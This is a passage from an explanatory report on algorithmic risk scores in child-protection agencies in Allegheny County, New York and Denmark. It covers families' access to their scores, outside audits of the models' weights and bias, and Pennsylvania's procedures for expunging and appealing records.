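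New York State's Digital Fairness Act, still a bill as of May 2025, would require agencies to tell people when they had used an automated tool on them and to let those people contest the decision. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports the bill. New York City Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez had also proposed outside teams to oversee the tools. Outside oversight would help catch faults in a model, but only the state bill would require the agency to tell a mother that it had scored her.

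### What Danish municipalities had to file and could withhold

Denmark's Decision Support tool left families even less to find. Villumsen and Rosholm (2021), in *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse*, the project's data protection assessment, describe a first pilot in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring from November 2018 to February 2019. Social workers gave each report their own risk score, then saw the model's score and rated the report again so that researchers could measure the model's influence. Neither the model's score nor the social worker's reasons went into the case file, so a parent who later asked for the file would have found no trace of the tool.

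The researchers planned a second pilot in which social workers would see the score before making their final assessment. Because the score could then affect real cases, they asked the law firm Poul Schmith what municipalities would have to do. The firm responded with *Forvaltningsretlig legalitetskontrol af Beslutningsstøtten* (2021), a legal review of the tool.

Danish authorities must file documents that matter to a case. The firm concluded that this duty covered the risk score, an overview of the data behind it, and an index showing which kinds of information had raised or lowered the score. The researchers had added the overview and the index because many social workers in the first pilot could not tell what the score was based on. Filing all three would also let people inside and outside the municipality check how it had handled a case.

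The family's right to see them was much weaker. Parents, and young people who are parties to a case, can normally ask for every document in it, but authorities may withhold internal documents, and the firm put all three in that category. It thought the municipality's interest in protecting its working process would generally outweigh the family's interest in seeing them. The municipality would still have to consider releasing more than the law required, and would generally have to give the family any fact that mattered to the decision and appeared only in the withheld documents.

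Danish law also requires an authority to let people comment before it decides their case. This duty, known as hearing the parties, covers facts and outside expert assessments that are important, unfavourable and not already known to the person. The firm concluded that a risk score was neither. It treated the score as the municipality's own professional assessment, made by machine, even though a university and a university college had built the tool. The overview might contain unfavourable facts, but the firm assumed that social workers would raise those with the family as part of their normal work.

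A municipality must also give reasons when it makes a written decision against someone. If the decision involves discretion, the reasons must include the main considerations behind it. The firm thought the decision letter did not have to mention the score, because the score would only support the social worker's judgement and would not be a main consideration.

Municipalities would still have to be able to explain and document, in every case, which variables went into the score and which raised or lowered it. They would also need a general description of the database, which anyone could request, with some exceptions. The municipality would therefore have a full explanation of a family's score but could usually refuse to release the documents containing it.

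Suppose that Dana Marlow, whose file contains another woman's history, lived in a municipality that followed this advice. She asks for her file, and the municipality withholds the data overview, which includes the removal of a baby she never had. If the social worker gave weight to that removal, someone should already have asked Dana about it. If it appears nowhere else and mattered to the decision, the municipality should disclose it to her separately. She could discover the mistake either way, but only if an official recognises that the entry mattered, and an official who thinks of the score as a minor aid may not.

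The firm's conclusions depend on the score remaining a minor aid. Yet Villumsen and Rosholm wrote that their assessment was necessary partly because decisions could become fully automated in practice. By June 2022 the project had dropped its plan to try the tool on real cases, so there was no second pilot in which a family could test the legal advice.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR separately lets people in the European Union find out what personal data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Poul Schmith concluded in 2021 that municipalities did not owe families this explanation, because a social worker would always make the decision. The firm added that the rules did not require a very detailed description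 even for automated decisions.

The EU Court of Justice has since clarified what the explanation must contain. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, in a form an ordinary person could understand. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed their result might be. If a company says an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person can see.

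That kind of explanation would help Dana more than a list of weights. If an official told her that her score would have been 9 instead of 18 without the removal nine years ago, she would immediately ask what removal they meant.

The ruling sets out what people should receive once Article 15(1)(h) applies, but a family would first have to show that there had been an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court held in SCHUFA (C-634/21), another credit case, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it relies on it heavily. In child protection, the argument would therefore be about how much weight staff give the score. Allegheny's default to investigate would be better evidence of reliance than the Danish plan to use the score as one consideration among several, but the GDPR does not apply to Allegheny.

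A family can use the rest of Article 15 without proving that a decision was automated. A score attached to a particular child is personal data, so the family could ask for the number, although national law can restrict that right.

### The reasons for keeping scores from families

Allegheny has long said that it hides the score from investigators to avoid biasing them, as the Associated Press (2017) reported in the tool's first year. An investigator who knows that a family scored 19 might look harder for signs of neglect or take a messy kitchen more seriously. This is a good reason to keep scores from investigators, but it does not explain why parents cannot have them. The county may worry that a parent would tell the caseworker the score, but it could avoid that by waiting until the investigation closes to share the score, or by giving it to the parent's lawyer if the case goes to court.

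In New York, ACS does not give the score to investigators or the quality assurance unit. But the unit reviews the roughly 6 percent of investigations that the model ranks highest, so anyone who knows how it chooses cases can infer that a family under review has a high score. The family is less likely to know, because ACS does not tell it about the model.

The Allegheny department gave stigma as a second reason in 2019. It accepted that any system would sometimes investigate the wrong children, and said limiting access to scores would reduce the stigma for them. That is a reason to keep scores from schools, employers and other agencies, which might think less of a family, but it doesn't apply to a parent seeing her own score. The score might still frighten her, especially if she thinks a 20 means she will almost certainly lose her child, so an agency that shared scores would need to explain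 them.

Protecting the person who made the report is a better reason for withholding some of the records. A score between 1 and 20 doesn't identify the caller, but the data behind it might. New York's model used the number and length of calls the agency had received about a child. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn whom ACS investigated twice, blamed one report on an ex-boyfriend and the other on a business partner. Investigators found both reports unfounded. Details of the calls might have confirmed her suspicions or led her to blame the wrong person. An agency could remove those details and still show a parent the jail bookings, diagnoses and earlier cases recorded under her name.

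The other people in the household also have a claim to privacy. A mother who saw every input to the score might learn about her partner's psychiatric treatment or an arrest that her adult son had not told her about. The agency could show each person only their own records and describe the rest in general terms. Dana would still find the entry for the stranger's baby, because it is in her own file. She could not check for errors in anyone else's records, so each adult in the household would have to ask separately to see their own.

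According to Defector, ACS says its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for staff to review and do not make final decisions. But the review can lead to more interviews with people who know the family and to consultations with the agency's lawyers. Even if nobody ever based a removal on a score, a parent would have good reason to want to know why the investigation had become more intrusive.

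### What parents have asked for

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families who had dealt with child-protection agencies, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms in large part because they distrusted the existing system. The researchers, two of whom had helped to build the Allegheny tool, recommended more transparency and better communication. These changes might make families more comfortable with a model, but they would not necessarily let a mother check the records behind her score. A general leaflet about the tool could satisfy the recommendation without giving her any way to find a mistake.

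In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare* (2022), Stapleton and colleagues asked participants to suggest alternatives to the models, including some that used little or no technology. For the study, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarised in 2024, the researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers, social workers and non-profit managers. Most responses to the models were negative. Participants thought the models spread surveillance and reinforced racism, and some said the money would do more good if agencies gave it to families. They also wanted affected families to have more say in whether and how agencies used such tools.

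The department judged that these concerns "did not appear justified", partly because the researchers had not shown participants the evidence that the Allegheny tool narrowed racial gaps. Although people may object to a model because they know little about it, the county withholds the scores that would let families compare its claims with their own cases, and a mother cannot tell from published averages whether her score is right. Participants had also asked agencies not to use ZIP codes or demographic factors. In New York, the severe-harm model that The Markup described used both a family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. Parents learned of the model from a news report seven years after the agency started using it.

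## What outside audits found in the Danish and Allegheny models

Two outside groups have learned more about these models than any scored parent could. In Denmark, three researchers obtained the formula behind Decision Support, a score from 1 to 10 that social workers tried on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. In Pennsylvania, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the Allegheny tool's weights and the data behind tens of thousands of old reports.

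### Getting the Danish formula

For *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) used a freedom of information request to obtain the model's structure, its weights and a partial account of how the developers had trained it. The documents did not explain how the developers had prepared the data, so the researchers wrote to the project's leader, the economist Michael Rosholm, who listed the steps by email.

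The project team refused most of the researchers' later requests, including those for the code, the evaluation and its results, and an unpublished article about a newer version of the model. The researchers also did not get the training data, which contained sensitive information about children. They therefore could not measure the model's accuracy or test whether it treated ethnic groups differently.

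They had a formula that anyone can work out by hand. The developers compared it with two more complex kinds of model, found that all three performed about equally well, and kept the formula because it was the most transparent.

### Nine variables and ten bands

The model predicts whether at least one of three things will happen within 180 days of a report: the child enters foster care or a similar placement, the municipality receives a severe report, or it starts a preventive measure under section 52 of the Social Services Act. A severe report alleges abuse of the child, a crime by the child or a parent's substance abuse. Section 52 measures range from practical help and youth clubs to foster care.

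The developers started with almost 300 variables and about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They used LASSO, as Allegheny did for its second version, to pick nine variables, and then set the weights with an ordinary linear regression. The formula adds one term for each variable to a constant:

total = 0.1175 + the sum of weight × (value − average) ÷ standard deviation

The table gives the numbers for each term. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the total changes when the value rises by one.

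| Variable | Weight | Average | Standard deviation | Effect of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's age in years | 0.0541 | 9.6308 | 4.8251 | +0.0112 |
| Reports in the past 90 days | 0.0122 | 0.4919 | 1.0474 | +0.0116 |
| Reports in the past 180 days | 0.0472 | 0.7724 | 1.4455 | +0.0327 |
| Report alleges a crime by the child | 0.0068 | 0.0130 | 0.1131 | +0.0601 |
| Report alleges physical or sexual abuse | 0.0212 | 0.0208 | 0.1428 | +0.1485 |
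| Report alleges substance abuse by a parent | 0.0245 | 0.0616 | 0.2403 | +0.1020 |
| Interventions in the past 180 days | 0.0116 | 0.0306 | 0.1790 | +0.0648 |
| Placements in the past year | −0.0002 | 0.0251 | 0.1777 | −0.0011 |
| Placements in the past five years | 0.0094 | 0.0680 | 0.3364 | +0.0279 |

The software then turns the total into a score, using cut-offs that put a tenth of the model's predictions in each band. Rounded to four places, they are:

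| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.0094 | 0.0421 | 0.0649 | 0.0879 | 0.1103 | 0.1312 | 0.1450 | 0.1863 | 0.2367 | no limit |

Hansen and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why a total of 0.24 should mean high risk. In this kind of regression, the total roughly estimates a probability, so a child who only just reaches a 10 has about a one in four chance of one of the three outcomes. A social worker who sees a 10 on a scale that runs from green to red could easily think the risk is much higher.

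### Three children

A child with no recorded history is below average on almost every variable, so the formula lowers the score by about 0.045, as much as being four years younger would. For such a child, the whole formula reduces to 0.0112 × age − 0.0354. The auditors worried about the effect on babies, who may have been maltreated without anyone noticing yet.

The auditors ran hypothetical children through the formula. A 17-year-old with no reports gets a total of 0.155 and a score of 8, based on age alone.

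Without a report, a 12-year-old starts at about 0.099, a score of 5. One ordinary report, perhaps for skipping school, adds 0.044 because it counts in both the 90-day and the 180-day totals. This raises the result to 0.143, a score of 7.

A newborn whose parents have been reported for substance abuse starts at −0.035. The report adds 0.044 and its type adds 0.102, for a total of 0.111 and a score of 6, two bands below a teenager who has never been reported.

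The 12-year-old's family could dispute the school's report. If the school had confused two pupils, removing the report would lower the score from 7 to 5. The 17-year-old's family could find no error in the file, because the date of birth is correct. They could only object to the weight the developers gave to age, which no caseworker can change. The likely complaint about the newborn's score is that it is too low, and the parents are unlikely to make that complaint.

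The auditors counted the report under assessment as one of the past reports, but the developers apparently did not. Each row of the developers' data was a report, so if every report had counted itself, the average for the past 90 days would have been at least 1, but it was 0.49. In the pilot, a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect scored 1, and would have scored at least 2 if that report had been counted.

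If the software counted only earlier reports, the 12-year-old who scored 7 had one earlier report as well as the current one, and would have scored 5 on a first report. The newborn would get a 4. A 17-year-old would still get an 8 on a first report about something ordinary. The problem with age would then be slightly worse than the published examples suggest, and it would affect children whom the tool would score in practice.

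The weight on age probably comes from what Danish authorities do. Hansen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between a child's age and the number of placements at that age, and one of 0.7 between age and the number of reports. They found no research showing that older children face more maltreatment, and young children may lack the words to tell anyone. A model that predicts placements and reports will give teenagers higher risk scores even if babies are in more danger.

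Their proposed remedy, which was to include children who had never been reported to the authorities in the training data, is less convincing. The tool runs only when a report arrives, so reported children are the right group to learn from. A 2023 policy brief that two of them co-wrote for the Crown Princess Mary Center at the University of Copenhagen compares training on the existing data to showing a machine only bad apples, but most of the children in the data went on to have none of the three outcomes.

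In a regression set up this way, the constant is roughly the average outcome, so about 12 percent of reports led to one of the three events. The auditors had estimated about 70 percent from public statistics on preventive measures. The developers probably counted only a narrow set of those measures, but the auditors could not find out which ones.

### Leakage, repeat reports and scores that confirm themselves

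Rosholm's team calculated the averages and standard deviations from all the data before splitting it into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing, so information from the test set leaked into the training. This leak probably changed very little, because with 120,000 reports, the averages of the whole set and of a random 70 percent of it would be almost identical. Hansen and colleagues cite research in which faults of this general kind cut an AUC by up to 0.35, but that figure is a poor guide here.

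A different data leak could have done more damage. Rosholm's list of steps does not mention keeping all of one child's reports on the same side of the split between training and test data, and a similar mistake with siblings inflated Allegheny's first AUC from about 0.70 to 0.77. The only accuracy figure the auditors found was an AUC of 0.749 for a version older than the one in the pilot, and nobody outside the team could recalculate it without the code.

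The auditors also object that the developers used severe reports as both a predictor and an outcome. An allegation of abuse, of a crime by the child or of a parent's substance abuse raises the score, and a new allegation of the same kind within 180 days counts as the maltreatment that the model predicts. The developers evidently did not use the same report as both, because its weight would then have been far larger than 0.15. But repeated calls, which helped persuade Allegheny to stop predicting new reports, would still distort this model. The first call would raise the child's score, and the second would count as proof that the high score was right, even if the municipality found nothing either time.

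Staff responses to a score can also make it look accurate. If a social worker places a child in care because of a score of 10, the placement goes into the data as a correct prediction. The developers trained the pilot model on reports made before the tool existed, so this had not yet happened. It would have become a problem once municipalities used the scores and the developers evaluated or retrained the model on the results.

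A placement last month falls within both the past year and the past five years, and the two weights together raise the score by 0.027. This seems to weaken the auditors' complaint that it is inconsistent for a placement in the past year to lower the score while one in the past five years raises it.

The audit also found that during the pilot, nobody told parents or children that an algorithm had scored them, and nobody offered them a way to opt out. According to the project's documents, a tool requiring consent would not be usable because the law obliges the municipality to assess every report anyway.

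### The developers' later version

The developers had moved on to another model by the time the audit appeared. Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling in child and family welfare*, describe a version that addresses several of these faults. It predicts only placement outside the home within 120 days of a report, so a second report no longer counts as maltreatment. It does not use ethnicity, gender, socio-economic status or the content of the report being assessed.

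The developers dealt with age by ranking each child's prediction against those for children of the same age. A 17-year-old now gets an 8 only if the model's prediction is high for a 17-year-old. This removes the advantage teenagers had in the old scores, but it changes what the number means. Danish authorities place teenagers more often than young children, so a teenager with an 8 is probably still more likely to enter care than a toddler with the same score. The developers claim that their scores meet a fairness test under which children with the same score have the same placement rate in every group, but the scores can hardly meet that test for age when each age is ranked separately.

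The new model has an AUC of about 0.86 on a test set of 52,649 reports about 27,341 children. The training set also has about 1.9 reports per child, which suggests that this time the developers kept all of each child's reports in the same set. Villumsen and colleagues also looked at reports that raised no concern during the investigation but were followed by a placement. The model put 60 percent of these in its top two bands, which the developers take as a sign that it could catch children whom social workers miss.

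The evidence on bias is harder to check because it comes from the developers' unpublished work. They report that social workers had treated boys and girls alike, with at most weak signs of discrimination by ethnicity, but that children from better-off families were much less likely to enter care than others with the same score. Even when socio-economic status is left out of the inputs, the model still learns from placements that it influenced.

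The model uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. It is harder to inspect than a plain logistic regression, and its AUC is only about two points higher than the 0.839 the regression reached on the same data. The Danish audit covered a nine-variable formula, but nobody could audit a model like this in the same way without the software.

The developers planned to make up for that by providing a data overview and an index of influences with each score. The legal advice would have let a municipality withhold both, but the developers wanted social workers to have the model visible in meetings with families. They also wanted the second pilot, which never took place, to test whether families could challenge the score and the information behind it.

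### The data behind the Allegheny reanalysis

In February 2018 Eubanks (2018), a critic of the tool, wrote that Allegheny County had published the list of variables in its model, but that the county and its contractors had refused to give her the weights. She argued that without them, outsiders could not tell whether a given record raised or lowered a family's score. By September 2020 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) was offering the weights to anyone who asked.

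The ACLU had the model's weights and data by July 2021. It worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses data for human rights cases, and published *The Devil is in the Details* in 2023. The county supplied the weights of several versions of the model, three months of live data from early 2021, and anonymised records of children on reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables each. These records were nearly identical to those the developers had used for the second version.

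Most of the analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021. The ACLU calls it version 2.1, while the county dates its third version from July 2019, so the two labels probably refer to the same model. The analysts applied the county's screening rules to the old reports to see which families the tool would have flagged. They also retrained the model without certain kinds of record and compared the results, and looked for pairs of people whose data differed in only one respect.

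### Race, probation and jail

Under the county's rules, the tool would have put 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households in the high-risk protocol, which makes an investigation the default. The ACLU counted a household as Black if the records listed anyone on the report as Black.

Much of this gap appears when the software combines children's scores. When the analysts looked at children one by one, each score from 2 to 19 covered similar shares of Black and non-Black families. When they gave each household the highest score among its children, Black households moved further up the scale. Their larger number of children does not explain this, since Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size. Among reports listing five or more children, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of the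 others.

These percentages describe what the tool would have recommended on reports made before it existed, and do not directly measure what staff did with it. They are compatible with the narrower gap in actual investigations that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, because a tool that flags more Black families can still be less unequal than screeners working without one.

Allegheny County's developers generally reported accuracy for each child, but screeners get one result per household. The ACLU measured the tool both ways, and it often looked best with the developers' method. When the analysts scored households instead, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and wider racial differences.

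The analysts then asked which records raised families' scores. Some variables record whether a person has *ever* been in a certain system, no matter how long ago or what happened next. A jail booking, for example, counts even if no conviction followed. In the old data, 65 percent of Black households included someone who had been in the county jail, compared with 40 percent of other households. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27 and 9 percent.

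Removing these variables barely lowered the model's AUC, which was 0.739 with every variable included and 0.737 after the analysts removed all the "ever" variables and retrained it. Removing juvenile probation alone also gave 0.737. Without the probation data, the share of families with a probation record whom the tool labelled high risk fell by more than 10 percent.

Because accuracy does not require the "ever" variables, keeping them is a policy choice, as the ACLU argues. But removing them reduced the racial gap in recommended investigations among the largest households only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Other records contain much of the same information, which explains why both the gap and the AUC changed so little.

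A father who spent a night in jail at 19 is in the same position as the Danish 17-year-old. His booking record is accurate, so he has nothing to correct. The variable would stay the same even if he then kept a clean record for 20 years.

### Disability records

The 2021 model had three variables drawn from records of publicly funded mental health and addiction services. One showed whether the child in the allegation had any history with these services, another whether the accused adult did, and the third how many days had passed since a parent last used one. Some people with such a history have a disability in the legal sense. The records don't include private treatment, so the variables also partly measure poverty.

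In both the old data and the live data from 2021, the ACLU found people whose records matched on everything the model used except the accused adult's history with these services. Those with a history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points could raise a household's score from 15 to 18, which would place it in the high-risk protocol. Retraining the model without any of these records again changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

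By 2023 the county was using a newer model with variables for specific diagnoses, which the second version had dropped. The ACLU had the newer model's weights but no data to test them on, so its figure of up to three points applies to the older model.

### The replies

The ACLU sent its paper to the county for comment on January 23 and February 22, 2023, and had received no response when it published.

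The county did defend its use of disability data to journalists, telling Ho and Burke (2023) in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination* that such data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that parents with disabilities might also need more support. It said that other risk assessments use similar information, that it had sometimes removed disability-related variables when updating the tool, and that it knew of no concerns about these variables from past evaluations or community feedback. That statement appeared eight days after the ACLU first wrote to the county.

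The county has answered only part of the criticism. A variable can be predictive on its own and still add almost nothing to a model that already has hundreds of others, and the ACLU's retraining suggests that this is true of the disability data. The county could have tested the model with and without that data itself, but it has published no such test in reply. When its Department of Human Services reviewed the research on such tools in April 2024, it concluded that the tool was reducing racial disparities and left out the ACLU's analysis. As of October 2026, Allegheny County's public page still cites an ethical review that approved the tool mainly because it was more accurate than what came before.

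In March 2023, the two lead developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, responded by email for *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, an Associated Press story in Youth Today. They said their work was transparent and that they had published the fields and methods for every model in full use. The ACLU had pointed to a footnote in which they called one statistical cut-off for choosing variables "rather arbitrary". They replied that it referred to their exploration of over 800 variables more than five years earlier.

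The same story reported that the developers had left criminal history and ZIP codes out of their Los Angeles model after people there worried about racial bias, while Allegheny's model continued to use such data. Asked about the difference, the developers pointed to their published methods. The Los Angeles decision supports the ACLU's view that the choice of variables is open to public argument.

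Because the county did not respond, it also remained unclear whether the ACLU had misread the data. Auditors who work from an agency's data need the agency to tell them about such mistakes, and a year earlier the county had done this for another group. According to *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), staff told the researchers in April 2022 that the county used a different dataset and different preparation steps for its own analysis. Two days later they met by video and agreed on new steps, and the researchers ran their study again. The ACLU offered to adjust its results in the same way, but the county did not take up the offer.

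The ACLU campaigns against tools like this one, which is a reason to read its framing with care. Its paper describes carefully what the numbers cover, but the short web summary, HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, contains two errors. It lists race among the inputs, although the county left race out, and describes the score as an aid to custody decisions, although staff use it at screening.

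### What an auditor can find and what a family can find

Andrew and Lauren Hackney, a Pittsburgh-area couple with developmental disabilities, took their baby daughter to hospital in 2021 or 2022 because she would not drink her bottles. Officials decided they had neglected her and put her in foster care, where she remained more than a year later. The Hackneys suspect the county's tool flagged them because of their disabilities, and in October 2022 their lawyer filed a federal civil rights complaint about it. The county would not tell them whether they had a score or what it was.

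Even if the Hackneys had seen their own score, they could not have known what it would have been without a particular record. The ACLU's analysts could find out by comparing two people who were alike in every other variable. A single family also cannot see racial gaps in recommendations, because detecting them takes thousands of files.

An audit can also find scores that are too low. A parent suspected of substance abuse is unlikely to complain to a Danish municipality that their newborn's score of 6 should be higher. The auditors noticed the problem because they could compare the newborn's score with a 17-year-old's.

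Neither audit could confirm that any record was true. The Danish researchers never saw any records, and the ACLU's records had no names. Dana Marlow's file listed the removal of a stranger's baby as hers. This would have looked like any other past removal to the analysts, and retraining the model would not have shown them the mistake, which Dana would have recognized at once.

Families also know facts that an accurate record leaves out. When a social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed his daughter, he took the question literally and said twice a day. The worker scolded him, and he had trouble explaining that the girl's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her too. An auditor with complete access to the data could not have supplied that explanation, whatever the worker wrote down.

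Audits also go out of date. By the time the ACLU published its audit, Allegheny County was using a newer model, and the Danish team had replaced its nine-variable formula before *Failing Our Youngest* came out. A family contests a score from the model currently in use, which may not be the one that was audited.

A parent who had the weights and her own data could do some of the auditors' work on her own case. With the Danish formula, she would need only nine facts about her child, most of which she already knows, and could work out in a few minutes how much a mistaken report had changed the score. Allegheny's weights would be little use to her, because she cannot see the values the software looked up for everyone on the report.

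## Correcting the records that feed a score

Suppose Dana Marlow, the mother whose file contains another woman's history, learns which records are behind her score of 18. She would want two entries deleted. One is the removal of a stranger's baby, which the county filed under Dana's name by mistake. The other is the school's report about Ruth's absences, which a caseworker investigated and did not support. Because the school did make that report, Dana can only wait for the record to expire or persuade someone to delete it early.

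### When a report expires

In Pennsylvania, the state keeps a copy of reports in its own database, and the county keeps another in its case management system, which the Allegheny tool reads. The state's Child Protective Services Law, set out in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Preliminary Provisions*, limits how long the state can keep its copy, based on what the county found.

The law labels an abuse report "indicated" if the county itself finds it supported, "founded" if the finding rests on the outcome of a court case, and "unfounded" if it is not supported. It labels general reports "valid" or "invalid".

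| Finding | When the state must delete its copy |
|---|---|
| Unfounded abuse report, or invalid general report | One year after the state received it |
| Unfounded abuse report, but the county took the family on for services | One year after the case closes, or when the child turns 23 |
| Valid general report, no services | Ten years after the state received it, or when the youngest child turns 23 |
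| Valid general report, with services | Ten years after services end, or when the youngest child turns 23 |
| Indicated or founded abuse report | When the child turns 23, though the perpetrator's name usually stays indefinitely |

When the limit on keeping a record is set in years, the state has up to 120 days after it runs out to delete the record. The school's report on Dana would be an invalid general report, so it could stay in the state database for one year plus those 120 days, about 16 months. If another teacher called in that time, the tool could count the old report when it scored the new one. If a family accepts help after an unfounded abuse report, that report stays on file longer because the year starts only when the case closes.

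The county can keep its copy even longer. In April 2019 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services told the public that the tool could not access a report after expungement. It gave the limits as one year and 120 days for unfounded reports, and five years and 120 days, or until the child turned 23, for founded ones. Two months later a state amendment, Act 54 of 2018, took effect and doubled the five-year limit on valid general reports. It also let counties keep information that the state has expunged, for use in "future risk and safety assessments and research". The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services describes that permission as indefinite.

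The county's assurance therefore no longer follows from the law. Counties don't have to keep expunged reports, and Rubin (2021), speaking for the state's child welfare office in *CPSL Amendment Testimony*, called keeping them an option. But the term "risk assessment" easily covers a screening score. If Allegheny keeps expunged reports, the school's report could still affect Dana's score long after the state has deleted it.

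The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services counted 39,486 reports of suspected abuse in 2025, of which 11.6 percent were substantiated. The state must eventually delete the other 34,900 or so, but counties may keep them. These figures do not include general reports.

The Pennsylvania Office of Children, Youth and Families (2021) proposed ending the state's time limits on keeping child-protection records so that caseworkers could see a family's full history, especially for children under six and families who move between counties. Penn State's Center for Safe and Healthy Children (2020), in *Issues Related to CPS Record Expungement from Statewide Information Systems*, cited research that children face similar risks of new reports and future harm whether or not investigators support the first report. It also described cases where agencies investigated the same sexual abuse allegation several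 times because nobody could see the earlier file.

Repeat investigations burden families too, which is a fair reason to let a caseworker read old reports but a weaker reason to let a model count them, because one persistent caller can make several.

Pennsylvania law bars a county from using an unfounded report in the state database as evidence when it decides whether a new abuse report is indicated. The county may still use the unfounded report for other authorised purposes, which leaves room for counting it at screening, before anyone has looked into the new allegation. If officials later conclude that a report was false, the state database carries a note saying so. The note would help a person reading the file, but software that counts earlier reports will still include the false one unless a programmer has set it to skip reports with such a note.

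Federal law similarly requires states to promptly expunge unsubstantiated cases from records that the public or employers can check, but it lets agencies keep them in their casework files to assess future risk.

### Appealing a listing in the state registry

A parent named as a perpetrator in an indicated report has more to lose than a parent with an unfounded one, but also has a better way to contest the report. Pennsylvania lists the accused person on a registry that employers check. The listing is temporary while a caseworker investigates, and becomes permanent once a child-welfare official and the county's lawyer approve the caseworker's finding of abuse. The state notifies the person of the finding by mail.

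Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Review and Expunction of Central Registries and Reporting Records* (2024) describes the appeal process. The person has 90 days from the notice to ask the secretary who runs the state department to amend or expunge the report on the grounds that it is inaccurate or kept unlawfully. If the secretary refuses or does not answer in time, the person has another 90 days to request a hearing. The agency must hand over the relevant evidence from its investigation and prove its case by substantial evidence, which state law defines as evidence that outweighs any inconsistent evidence. The judge has 45 days to decide, or 60 with an extension.

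In practice, an appeal can take much longer. In *Being suspected of child abuse can land you in this Pa. database*, Boden (2025) spoke to a woman from Allegheny County who won her appeal but waited about a year and a half after the hearing for the ruling, and stayed on the registry throughout. Judges decided 166 appeals in 2024, and the state removed the person from the registry in 154 of them. Another 540 appeals filed that year were still pending.

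The 93 percent success rate covers only people who appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all listings are wrong. The state added 4,756 people in 2024, and those who appeal probably have stronger cases or better help than those who don't. Marisa McClellan, a family lawyer who used to run a county child-welfare agency, told Boden that people who had hired a lawyer were the most likely to succeed, and that the facts mattered less. Still, the figure suggests that many parents who missed the deadline would have won.

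A founded report is harder to remove, because the person must produce a court order reversing or vacating the decision behind it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court loosened this rule in 2021 in *J.F. v. Department of Human Services*, summarised on Justia. J.F. had already appealed against two indicated reports when she entered a diversion programme for the related criminal charges. The county then relabelled the reports as founded and asked the judge to dismiss her appeal. The Supreme Court held that a person in her position is entitled to a hearing unless another forum has already held one that was recorded and included evidence.

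Someone who misses the 90-day deadline can still ask the secretary at any time to amend or expunge a record for good cause. According to Justia's *Amendment or expunction of information* (2023), good cause includes newly discovered evidence that an indicated report is inaccurate. Renee, a mother in Philadelphia whom Boden interviewed, went on the registry in 2019 for not scheduling a recommended dental procedure for her autistic son, and she lost her job at a childcare centre. She cleared her name in 2025, on her second attempt, by appealing directly to the secretary.

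The 90-day appeal does not cover the records most likely to matter to a score. A mother with a valid general report for neglect, which the state keeps for ten years, can only ask the secretary to find good cause to change it. Even after a successful appeal, the county may still use its copy. The state must tell the county about an expungement within ten days, and the county then has ten days to expunge its own record. But counties may keep expunged reports for risk assessment, and the rule allowing this makes no exception for reports that a judge has found to be wrong. A court might read the rule more narrowly, but as worded it could let a county expunge a report and continue to score the parent on the same allegation.

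### A record about the wrong person

None of this would help Dana get the removal of the stranger's baby out of her file. The state has not named her as a perpetrator, so she has nothing to appeal, and the original record of the removal correctly names the other woman. Only the staff who run the county's linked database can separate the two women's files. Call screeners cannot change a score, and families cannot use the county's channel for reporting a wrong one.

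A jail booking could go wrong in the same way, or the jail could have made the mistake, for instance because someone gave Dana's name when arrested. She might be able to correct it through Pennsylvania's procedure for criminal history records, which FindLaw reproduces, if a county's list of bookings counts as such a record. She would have to specify which part is wrong and what it should say, and the agency would have 60 days to review her challenge. If it refused, she would have 30 days to appeal to the state's Attorney General, who would hold a new hearing, and she could then appeal to the Commonwealth Court, according to Justia's *2021 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2021).

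Anyone challenging a criminal record should check all of it first, because they will have to prove any error they leave unchallenged the first time if they contest it later. If the challenge succeeds, the agency that holds the record gives them the names of the bodies outside criminal justice that received the wrong information, so they can at least find out whether the child-protection agency was one of them.

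Federal health privacy rules set a separate procedure for treatment records. A patient can ask a clinic to amend a record, and the clinic normally has 60 days to answer. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete.

The tool uses a corrected record only when it next runs, which happens when someone makes another report. Nobody recalculates the old score of 18, and Dana could not check that the correction had worked because the county does not show families their scores. By contrast, the Danish formula is published, so anyone can work out that deleting a mistaken school report lowers a 12-year-old's score from 7 to 5.

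### What the courts require of registries

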